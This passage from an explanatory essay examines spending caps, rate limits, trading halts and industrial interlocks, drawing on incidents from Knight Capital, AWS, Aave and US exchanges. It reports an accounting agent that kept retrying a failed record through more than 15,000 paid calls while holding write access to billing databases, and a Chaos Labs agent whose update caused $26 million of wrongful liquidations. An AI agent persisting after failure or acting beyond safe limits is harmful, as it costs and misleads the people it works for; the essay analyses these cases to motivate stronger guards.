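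Knight's own $2 million limit for the 33 Account might have been too tight to serve as an automatic stop for the whole router. The account also briefly held other kinds of positions, and a firm of Knight's size could plausibly exceed $2 million on an ordinary morning. But the limit didn't need to be precise, because even a cap of $1 billion, 500 times as large, would have avoided about 85 percent of the loss.

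Whether a cap would have tripped depended on how it measured exposure. Subtracting short positions from long ones would have given a final exposure of only $350 million, so a $500 million cap on that figure would never have tripped. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups had another gap because they ignored orders that had been sent but not yet executed.

The SEC also suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This gives a much tighter cap than any firm-wide limit, because a router should not trade more shares than customers ordered. It also avoids the need to choose a threshold. Power Peg's counter had enforced this cap until 2005. On 1 August, another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it had no way to send that information to the router.

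### Spending alerts and limits that halt

AI agents that make paid calls to other software can run up a bill the way Knight's router ran up a position. A financial-services company assigned an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, and the agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill. The case became known through *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business, and through *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026). *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

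The agent came across a record with a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. Instead of stopping, the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. The calls averaged about $3.30 each, so no single call would have stood out on an invoice, but the agent was making more than four a second.

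Churchill argues that companies confuse seeing their costs with controlling them. A spending alert sends a message when a threshold is passed but lets the agent keep working, while a halting limit blocks the next call. A $500 limit would have stopped this agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. An alert at $500 would have helped only if the cost had shown up promptly and someone had then read the message and known how to shut the agent down.

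Costs often show up late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud logs record a call within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. A billing alert would have reached the accounting company long after the agent had finished. An alert on the number of calls could have arrived while the agent was still running, though someone would still have had to act on it.

A limit that halts spending is no better if it relies on the same late data. Amazon lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as withdrawing permissions, but these run only when the budget figures refresh. A practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that someone with a stolen key could keep using it for hours before the cut-off, long enough to account for an entire $14,000 loss. Tom's Hardware describes a similar case in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. Jesse Davies,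 an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of about $7 and woke up to a bill of over $18,000. An attacker had used a forgotten key to send more than 60,000 requests, and the charges had also exceeded a $1,400 spending cap.

Before relying on a "budget" or "cap" in a settings page, a customer should therefore find out whether it stops anything and how old its figures are. A guard is safer if it keeps its own count at the point where calls leave the agent. Before each call, it reserves the most the call could cost, and afterwards it replaces the reservation with the actual cost. This also prevents the overshoot possible in *Agent Contracts*, where an agent can exceed its limit by one call, or would by 50 if it ran 50 calls at once.

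The agent at the accounting company could write directly to the billing databases, so the damage went beyond money. A budget of 150 calls still allows up to 150 bad changes. Churchill would have let the agent only propose corrections, with a person or a second check applying them.

### A cap on removing servers

A rate cap can also restrain another guard. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced such a cap after an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start of the outage to a check made too early. A program that publishes network addresses confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then badly delayed. By the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in place, which it overwrote. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan and with it every address for DynamoDB,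 a major database service. This is the same kind of mistake as checking a budget and reserving the money in separate steps.

The guard caused trouble hours later, during the recovery. AWS's load balancers spread customers' traffic over many servers, and a health check system removes any server that fails a check. New servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed their checks, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in entire zones (separate groups of data centres) out of service. Where the remaining servers couldn't carry the load, customers got connection errors. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, all the healthy servers returned to service, and the errors stopped.

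AWS said it would add a "velocity control mechanism" that limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It did not publish the limit. The idea makes sense because removals that are each reasonable can together take away too much capacity. If one server in 20 fails its check, it is probably broken. If 15 fail together, the check itself may well be wrong, and even if it is right, the other five can't handle the traffic of 20. When a whole zone really does fail, the cap will leave some customers reaching broken servers for longer.

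Engineers also used rate caps to end another part of the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so many connections to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, which made the queue longer. At 4:14 a.m. engineers started limiting the incoming work and restarting machines, and by 5:28 the system had caught up. The limits also caused "request limit exceeded" errors on many legitimate requests, and engineers began to relax them only at 11:23. AWS now plans to improve the throttling in a related system by basing it on the length of the queue, so that it can leave normal loads unrestricted.

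### Aave's price cap

In March 2026, two rate caps on the lending service Aave combined to cause about $26 million of wrongful liquidations. Aave is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that lets a borrower deposit one cryptocurrency token as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may liquidate the loan, which means repaying the debt and taking collateral in return, plus a small bonus.

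One common form of collateral is a token called wstETH. Its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as it earns rewards, by less than a tenth of a percent a week. An attacker who could push this rate up artificially could borrow more than the collateral was worth. Aave therefore limits how fast the rate can rise, with a formula given in Chaos Labs' *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025):

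maximum rate = snapshot rate + growth per second × (time now − snapshot time)

The snapshot is an exchange rate from a past date, and the growth per second comes from the highest yearly growth that Aave considers plausible. When the live rate is above the maximum, Aave uses the maximum.

Someone has to refresh the snapshot periodically, and a bad refresh could defeat the cap. Aave therefore also limited increases in the stored snapshot rate to 3 percent every 3 days.

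On 10 March an automated agent run by Chaos Labs, a risk-management firm, made its first update, about two hours after Aave's governance process authorised it. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the stored rate was 1.1572, and the agent tried to replace it with 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. That rise of 6.1 percent exceeded the limit, so the stored rate went up only to 1.1919. But the limit didn't apply to the snapshot time, which was set to seven days before the update.

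The formula now treated 1.1919 as last week's exchange rate. It added a week of growth and produced a maximum of 1.1939, while the live rate was about 1.229. Aave immediately undervalued all wstETH collateral in two of its markets by 2.85 percent.

That was enough to liquidate borrowers who had borrowed close to the limit, as Aave allows when the collateral and the debt normally move together. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, counts 47 liquidations in about two minutes in *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), and Chaos Labs found 34 affected accounts. All of these loans had been sound one block earlier. The liquidations totaled $26 million, but the borrowers lost much less because most of the collateral repaid debts they owed. LlamaRisk puts their loss at $1.03 million, of which about $761,000 was extra collateral taken because of the low price and $267,000 was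 liquidation bonuses. The compensation plan drew on recovered funds and Aave's treasury, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

The liquidations were over after two minutes, but correcting the price took just over four hours. No person could have reacted in time, so only a check before the update would have helped. LlamaRisk describes one in its reply to the post-mortem, in which Chaos Labs could have run the update on a copy of the live blockchain and looked at whether the price cap became active. Even without a simulation, Chaos Labs could have compared the new cap with the current rate. Either test would have shown that the cap, 1.1939, was below the rate of about 1.229. The result would have been the same every time, because the calculation didn't depend on chance or on the market.

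The two firms disagree about what went wrong. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* blames a misaligned configuration and denies any flaw in the underlying design. LlamaRisk replies that the program's 3 percent limit was fixed and known, so the agent should have respected it. LlamaRisk seems right about the limit, although it had a stake in the argument because it was also asking for the power to co-sign such updates.

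The 3 percent limit was about a hundred times the ordinary movement of wstETH over three days, so in normal use it was an absurdity bound. Chaos Labs explained to Aave's users that it tripped on a legitimate update because nobody had refreshed the snapshot for over a year. A rate cap measures the change from the last stored value, and after a long enough gap a legitimate correction can be as large as an attack. The 2025 proposal had suggested a limit of 5 percent every 14 days. That would have allowed a snapshot of about 1.215 and left the price roughly 1 percent too low, which might still have caused the most heavily indebted accounts to be liquidated.

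The worse decision was to apply half of an update. The rate and the time were only meaningful as a pair, but the limit reduced the rate and let the time through unchanged. If the program had rejected both, the old snapshot would have stayed in force with a maximum well above the true rate, and no borrower would have lost anything that day.

Chaos Labs now plans to check every update against the current rate before sending it. When the limit prevents a full update, its software will choose a snapshot time that fits the rate it can set. But Chaos Labs resists a suggestion to pause liquidations whenever the price drops abnormally. The cap is meant to reject a live rate that has been manipulated in an attack, so it has to be able to sit below the live rate.

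Failing to update the snapshots is also unsafe, because the cap grows faster than the real exchange rate. LlamaRisk (2026) checked Aave's other price caps in April and found snapshots up to 810 days old. For one token, sUSDe, the cap was 52 percent above the true rate, so an attacker could have inflated the price by about half before the cap limited it.

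## Trading halts in stock markets

Citigroup's limits in 2022 and Knight Capital's in 2012 each applied only to the firm's own orders. Stock exchanges also have guards that halt trading for everyone when a price moves too far, regardless of who moved it.

A market-wide halt stops trading in all stocks after a large fall in an index, usually measured from the previous day's close. A price band blocks trades in a single stock outside a range around its recent price, and can lead to a short pause. Someone who can't sell a paused stock can still sell other stocks, or bet against the index to offset the risk. During a market-wide halt, they have to keep what they own until trading resumes.

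### The flash crash and the rule that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many US stocks collapsed and then recovered within minutes. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) count over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed. Cancelling trades can hurt a trader who bought at the low price and then sold at a profit, because the trader loses the purchase, still owes the shares, and may have to buy them at a worse price.

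A month later the exchanges introduced a circuit breaker for single stocks. If a large stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, its exchange paused trading in the stock for at least five minutes. The rule reacted to completed trades, so at least one bad trade had to happen before it tripped. One mistaken trade could also halt an otherwise normal stock.

The replacement, called "limit up-limit down", checks the prices that people offer before they trade. The exchanges phased it in between April 2013 and May 2014. It works in five steps:

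1. A central data processor averages the prices of a stock's trades over the last five minutes. This average becomes the reference price. To keep it steady, the processor changes it only when the new average differs by at least 1 percent, and at most once every 30 seconds.
2. The processor sets a band around the reference price. For stocks above $3, the band is 5 percent either way for large companies and busy funds (Tier 1) and 10 percent for the rest (Tier 2). Cheaper stocks have wider bands.
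3. Nobody may trade outside the band. If the lowest price at which anyone will sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest price at which anyone will buy rises to the top, the stock enters a limit state that lasts at most 15 seconds.
4. If traders fill or withdraw all the orders at the edge within 15 seconds, trading continues as normal. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere the stock trades.
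5. Trading restarts with an auction, which gathers buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. That price becomes the new reference.

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has traded at an average of $40, so its 5% band runs from $38 to $42. A trader trying to sell 1,000 shares mistakenly enters an order to sell 10 million at any price. The order fills every bid down to $38, then stops because trades below that price are not allowed. The unsold shares remain on offer at $38 and start the 15-second clock. If the trader cancels the order in time, trading returns to normal without a pause. Otherwise, trading pauses for five minutes, which gives other traders time to see that the stock is cheap and enter bids for the auction.

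Like the rate caps in the previous section, the band limits how fast a price can fall but not how far, because the band follows the price. In a steady fall, the five-minute average equals the price two and a half minutes ago. The price gets 5 percent below that average only if it drops by about 2 percent a minute, or about 1.6 percent if the reference price is as stale as the rules allow. A stock that lost 1 percent a minute would fall 45 percent in an hour without reaching the edge of its band.

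A price band does not clearly work better than a plain halt. Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated both in an artificial market and found basically the same effect when both used the same price range and period. The band did worse when its period was shorter than the time orders stayed in the market before expiring. Their comparison applies only to erroneous orders in single stocks, the case that limit up-limit down handles most naturally.

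### What the SEC's economists found

Moise and Flaherty compared the period from December 2012 to early April 2013, when the old circuit breaker applied, with the 78 trading days from 12 May to 29 August 2014, when the bands applied to all stocks for the whole day.

| | Tier 1, old rule | Tier 1, bands | Tier 2, old rule | Tier 2, bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses per day | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 29.19 |
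| Cancelled trades per day | 152 | 160 | 110 | 120 |
| Cancelled trades per 100,000 trades | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.77 | 1.54 |

Pauses fell by half for large stocks but rose about sixtyfold for small ones, even though small stocks have wider bands. The 15-second wait kept most limit states from triggering pauses. Tier 2 securities entered nearly 963,000 limit states, and only 0.2 percent lasted the full 15 seconds.

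Many of the remaining pauses resulted from the rule's design. In 2014 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. At 9:45 a.m. the band for a Tier 2 stock with a reference price of $20 therefore shrank from $16–24 to $18–22, and an offer to buy at $23 became unacceptable although nothing about the stock had changed. Thirty-six percent of all Tier 2 pauses occurred in the five minutes after 9:45.

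Bad reference prices also caused halts. If a stock had no opening trade, the processor used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For a rarely traded stock worth $20, a bid of $5 and an offer of $25 give a midpoint of $15. Even the doubled band then only reaches $18, so nobody can trade the stock at $20. An amendment in 2016 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price.

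The rule also has a gap when the highest bid drops below the band while the lowest offer stays inside it. Traders can't use that bid, but no countdown to a pause starts, so this can go on indefinitely unless the exchange declares one. In under four months, Tier 2 stocks stayed in this condition for over half an hour more than 4,000 times, and the exchanges' data contain no case in which an exchange used its power to declare a pause.

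Moise and Flaherty examined whether pauses followed real news by looking at where prices went afterwards. In Tier 1, the price returned to its earlier range within a minute of reopening after 87 percent of pauses, though the sample was only 16 pauses. In Tier 2, it did so after 46 percent of pauses, and only 1 percent led to a lasting move. The other 53 percent were in securities with less than $1,000 of trading in the minute before the pause.

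The designers meant the 15 seconds to absorb brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the pause to give traders time when news had changed a stock's value. By that standard, nearly all the pauses were false alarms. But a pause before a price recovers may have saved someone from selling far too cheaply, so I would not count it as a false alarm. A guard against mistaken prices should trip in such cases. The pauses in stocks that hardly anyone was trading are harder to defend, although they too probably did little harm.

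The study's best-known result concerns erroneous trades. Blocking trades outside the band should have reduced them, but Moise and Flaherty conclude that there was no reduction compared with the old rule. The daily number of cancelled trades rose slightly in both tiers. (For Tier 2 the rise is only weakly significant, and as a share of all trades cancellations fell.)

This measure is weak evidence in either direction. The trading data don't include the reason for a cancellation, so the count includes trades cancelled for reasons other than error, and it misses some erroneous trades. For Tier 1 stocks above $50 and Tier 2 stocks above $25, the bands were wider than the exchanges' own thresholds for calling a trade erroneous, so a trade inside the band could still qualify. The count also treats a trade that is 6 percent off the same as one that is 60 percent off, though the rule's main purpose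 was to stop large errors like the latter.

The summer of 2013 gives another reason for doubt, because something other than the bands was evidently reducing cancellations. Only Tier 1 had bands then, and its cancellations fell by 25 percent compared with the old rule, while cancellations in Tier 2, which had no bands, fell by 39 percent.

### The pauses of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, extreme price swings triggered trading pauses in many exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like stocks. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a spike in trading combined with a retreat by the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell. A fund's correlation with the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, strongly predicted whether its trading paused. Pauses were less likely in funds whose shares normally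 traded frequently.

A fund is worth roughly what its holdings are worth, so if its price drops sharply and theirs don't, the drop is probably a mistake and a pause seems reasonable. But the bands check each security separately, and on that morning one cause affected many funds at once. AWS's health checks had the same problem, where each removal was defensible but together they took away too much capacity.

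The exchanges later proposed moving nearly all of these products to Tier 1, which would have narrowed the usual band from 10 to 5 percent. They found that the price moved back after more than 60 percent of the trades that the narrower band would have blocked, whether measured over five minutes or ten. On those figures, most of the blocked trades would have been bad, but a large minority would have been good. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejected the proposal because the exchanges had not shown that it met the legal standard.

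Overnight trading has led to a different design. NYSE Arca is due to start trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves fixed price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the official close or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20 percent above whichever is higher. A stock that closed at $50 and last sold at $48 can trade between $38.40 and $60 all night.

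When a stock hits an overnight band, its main exchange may halt it, but there is no automatic pause. A halted stock stays halted until the night session ends. With few people trading at night, a five-minute auction might not produce a sensible price, so waiting until morning is probably wise. The exchanges describe these bands as temporary and plan to revise them with data from the first months.

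### Market-wide halts in March 2020

The US introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under rules in effect since 2013, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 percent. The 7 and 13 percent halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

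As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the 7 percent circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days. The exchanges, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, reviewed the halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
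| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The mechanism worked, in that the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities each time and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The links to other markets were slower. The Chicago exchange CME stopped trading in S&P 500 futures by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges voided about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts.

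CME's overnight price limit on S&P 500 futures, another guard, may have made those mornings worse. Before the first three halts, the futures had fallen 5 percent overnight and hit the limit, so their price could no longer show how much further people expected stocks to fall. CME has since widened the limit to 7 percent and now reopens the futures five minutes before stocks open, so that traders have a current price to use.

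The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that the volatility of quoted prices fell after each reopening to levels typical of other days that spring. But prices are usually most volatile near the open, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of it, so some of the calming would have happened anyway. The index also closed below the 7 percent level on three of the four days. A halt doesn't have to prevent a justified fall, so it is hard to define when one has succeeded.

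Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen said the data contain no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index approached the threshold.

### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do so, they push the price to the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

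Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect from a model in which nobody panics over the halt. In the basic version, from a 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The market closes for the rest of the period if the share price falls below (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

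Suppose the optimists value the share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. While the market is open, the price is an average of these values, weighted by each group's wealth. If the pessimists hold a fifth of the wealth, the price is about $98. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which is safe enough as long as they can sell when bad news arrives. Once the market closes they can't sell, and a large enough loss would leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the closure. Only the pessimists can buy these shares, and they pay $90.

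So the threat of a halt can lower the price by $8 without any news about the company. The optimists start selling well before the price reaches the threshold, which makes it fall faster as it gets closer. The effect is stronger when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If they held half, the open-market price would already be about $95 and could fall only $5 more.

The draft also finds that a tighter threshold makes the largest daily price swings rarer, but it makes medium-sized ones more common and raises volatility on a typical day. In the 2024 paper, whether investors are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt hurts people who trade to share risk, but it can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

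A model in which a halted market never reopens overstates the danger of a 15-minute halt. The paper therefore also tests the model's predictions on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the next threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. These results match the model, but markets also tend to be more volatile after a large fall when no halt is near. The market approached a threshold so few times that it is difficult to separate the effect of a nearby halt from the effect of the fall itself.

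Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a circuit breaker by running the same market with and without one. Moise and Flaherty cite an experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2001), in which a circuit breaker made people trade sooner but did not affect how well prices reflected information.

### China's four days

In January 2016, China's stock market regulator introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large stocks, and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The index triggered both on 4 January, the first day of the rule, reaching the second threshold seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. It triggered both again on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

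The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably part of the problem. After the first halt the market was only 2 percentage points from closing for the day, so anyone who needed to sell had good reason to do so immediately. The same thing had happened in the US on 27 October 1997, when a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, or 4.54 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening the index was down 550 points, which closed the market early. The American thresholds that day were equivalent to falls of about 4.5 and 7.1 percent, almost the same as China's. In March 2020 the gap in the US was 6 percentage points, and the market never reached the second threshold.

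China's thresholds were also tight for such a volatile market. Chen recommends setting thresholds relative to a market's normal volatility, but warns that if people anticipate the halt, data from before the rule will underestimate how often it trips. South Korea may have a similar problem. It stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8 percent fall, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports the eighth halt of the year on 29 July 2026. On 15 October, both of the country's main indexes tripped the rule, according to Xinhua's *South Korea's KOSPI, KOSDAQ trigger circuit breaker after plunging over 8 pct* (2026). The US rule tripped on only one day between 1988 and the end of 2019. An 8 percent fall is no longer very unusual in South Korea, but the halts don't prove a magnet effect, since the market may have become more volatile.

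### Evidence against a magnet

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found no magnet effect in 3,271 short interruptions in single stocks on two large European exchanges. As prices approached the threshold, trading slowed and volatility fell, and falling prices even reversed. Some of the thresholds were public and others secret. Traders can't rush to trade before prices reach a threshold they don't know, so a magnet effect should appear only with public thresholds, but Clapham found the same pattern for both.

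The simplest way to reconcile this with Chen's results is that a short halt in one stock does traders little harm, because they can wait a few minutes or hedge with another security. In a market-wide halt, nobody can exit their positions, and if the market closes for the day, they have to hold them overnight. The cause of the price move may matter too. A single stock often drops because there are briefly too few buyers, and such a drop tends to reverse by itself, whereas a 7 percent fall in the whole market usually has a cause that a pause won't remove.

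The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, studied the market-wide halts of March 2020 and found that traders held back just before them. That counts against a magnet effect, but less than it seems to, because traders had little time to rush before three of the four halts. They had one second of trading on 16 March and four to six minutes on 9 and 12 March. They had much longer on 18 March, and the number of shares on offer at the best prices just before that halt was close to its January level, which is some evidence that traders weren't fleeing.

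Studies of China also disagree about what happened close to the threshold. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility in index futures stayed stable when a halt was imminent, but sudden price jumps became more likely, so a study that measured only volatility would have missed the effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that stocks were drawn more strongly to their individual upper price limits when a market-wide halt was near, though it relies on a small group of stocks.

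If the cost of being trapped causes the magnet effect, the effect should be stronger for daily price limits on single stocks, which can block trading beyond a set price until the next day, than for Clapham's brief interruptions. Research on Taiwan and Korea found a magnet effect, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), but *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite for China. The cost of being trapped is therefore a plausible but not an established explanation.

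One proposal is to change what triggers the halt. In the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt based on volatility has weaker side effects than one based on the price level. Chen similarly suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. Such a trigger would be harder to explain to the public, and a regulator would have to define disorderly trading in advance.

### How far the lessons carry over

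The magnet effect is a poor reason to reject a refund cap or a pressure limit on a machine. Traders try to predict each other, and a halt changes what they predict, but a refund cap doesn't change how many customers are owed money. The effect becomes relevant when the people affected can see a limit coming and lose something by being stopped, as when a department spends the rest of its budget before a freeze. In such cases, records from before the limit existed are a poor guide to how often it will trip.

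The evidence on price bands carries over more easily to runtime guards, because much of it concerns the mechanism rather than traders' expectations. Checking an order before it trades prevents a loss that the old circuit breaker could only react to. Almost all limit states in small stocks ended within the 15-second wait, without a trading pause. A wrong reference price blocked correct trades, and a band that narrowed on a schedule tripped on stocks whose prices hadn't moved. A shop's refund limit could have either of these faults even if nobody knew the limit existed.

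Neither body of evidence gives a good estimate of the harm prevented. Market-wide halts are too rare, and nobody can observe what would have happened on 16 March 2020 without one. Single-stock pauses are common enough to study, but researchers would need to know which trades the bands blocked and what those trades would have cost. The exchanges came closest when they analyzed narrower bands for funds, because they checked which actual trades a tighter limit would have stopped. Any operator with a log of past actions can test a proposed limit in the same way, as long as the limit won't change how people act.

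## Industrial interlocks

It is hard to say how much harm trading halts have prevented, but engineers who protect chemical plants and factory machines at least try to estimate how often each guard will fail when needed. A direct comparison is also possible, because the same software error once affected two machines, one with interlocks and one without.

### Sensor, logic and actuator

An interlock has a sensor, logic and an actuator. On a petrol tank, a sensor near the top detects that the level is too high, and a relay or small computer (the logic) signals a valve on the inlet pipe (the actuator) to close. The tank's ordinary controller has its own gauge and normally stops the filling much earlier, so the interlock acts only when the controller has failed. If the two shared a sensor, one fault could disable both. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also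 warns about shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff.

HSE reserves "interlock" for a device that blocks a dangerous command, such as starting a press while its guard is open, and calls the tank's automatic shut-off a "trip". The press can become available again as soon as the guard closes, but a tripped system should normally stay shut down until a person resets it, because the pump might otherwise restart with the fault still present.

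The tank also has a safe state, which makes the design much easier. Electric power holds the inlet valve open against a spring, and the interlock closes the valve by cutting the power. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut also closes it, so many faults in the interlock stop the flow needlessly instead of leaving the valve open when it should close. Emergency cooling is harder to protect because it needs power to work, and some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe off state.

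### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is any event that should trigger the interlock, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the interlock doesn't act. Multiplying the PFD by the number of demands a year gives the expected number of accidents a year. If a tank would overflow once every ten years without its interlock, and the interlock fails on 1 percent of demands, the tank should overflow about once in 1,000 years.

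The international standard IEC 61508 sorts interlocks into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants such as refineries. For interlocks that face at most one demand a year, the levels are:

| Level | Fails on this share of demands |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10 percent |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent |

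For more frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. A SIL also covers how engineers design, test and maintain the system. It applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a SIL 3 sensor alone doesn't make a SIL 3 interlock. For comparison, HSE assumes that a person responding to an alarm fails about 10 percent of the time, or 1 percent at best.

The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected. If the valve seizes in the open position, filling continues as usual and nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Suppose an interlock with one channel (one sensor, logic unit and valve) has 2 such failures per million hours, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test the chance that it has failed is roughly zero, and just before the next test it is about 1.75 percent. The average is half of that:

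PFD ≈ λT / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

Here λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The interlock fails on about 0.9 percent of demands, which is just inside the range for SIL 2.

Suppose there is a second, identical channel, and either channel can stop the filling. Squaring 0.88 percent gives a failure probability of 0.0077 percent, or one failure in 13,000 demands. This is slightly too low even if the channels are fully independent, because both are most likely to be in a failed state late in the year. The correct average is (λT)² / 3, or about 0.010 percent.

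Shared failures matter far more than independent ones. One technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or dirt in the petrol may jam both valves. Suppose 10 percent of each channel's failures also disable the other. Shared failures then contribute a tenth of a single channel's 0.88 percent failure probability, or 0.088 percent, and independent failures add 0.008 percent, for a total of 0.096 percent. The second channel therefore makes the interlock about 9 times as reliable, not 114 times, as squaring the single-channel probability would suggest. A third identical channel would still leave the 0.088 percent from shared failures.

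Testing more often can reduce failures more than adding a second channel. A single channel tested every month fails on 0.073 percent of demands, a lower rate than two channels tested once a year. But this assumes that a test finds every fault and leaves the interlock working. If one test in 100 leaves it switched off until the next test, the probability of failure on demand rises by about 1 percentage point, no matter how often staff test.

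### Voting between channels

Adding channels can also cause unnecessary stops, because any channel may trip when nothing is wrong. Designers therefore choose how many channels must trip to stop the process. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel is enough, while a two-out-of-three arrangement requires at least two.

The table uses the failure rate and yearly tests from the example. It is also based on the assumptions that each channel trips needlessly once in ten years, that staff repair a channel within a day if it trips alone, and that 10 percent of failures of both kinds are shared between channels.

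| Arrangement | Fails on demand | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.88% | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 0.096% | One in about 5 years |
| Two out of two | 1.7% | One in about 100 years |
| Two out of three | 0.11% | One in about 100 years |

With two channels, reducing misses increases needless stops, and vice versa. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both but requires a third channel. It also lets staff test one channel while the other two stay in service. Almost all the remaining failures affect more than one channel at once, so voting cannot correct them.

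Redundancy also depends on someone noticing when one channel has failed. SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail* points out that companies often save money by wiring the dual-channel switches of machine guards in series, which can let two faults hide each other.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

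The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current, because the beam first passes through a metal target and a filter that absorb most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter, it could kill the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for many of these checks and did not duplicate all the hardware.

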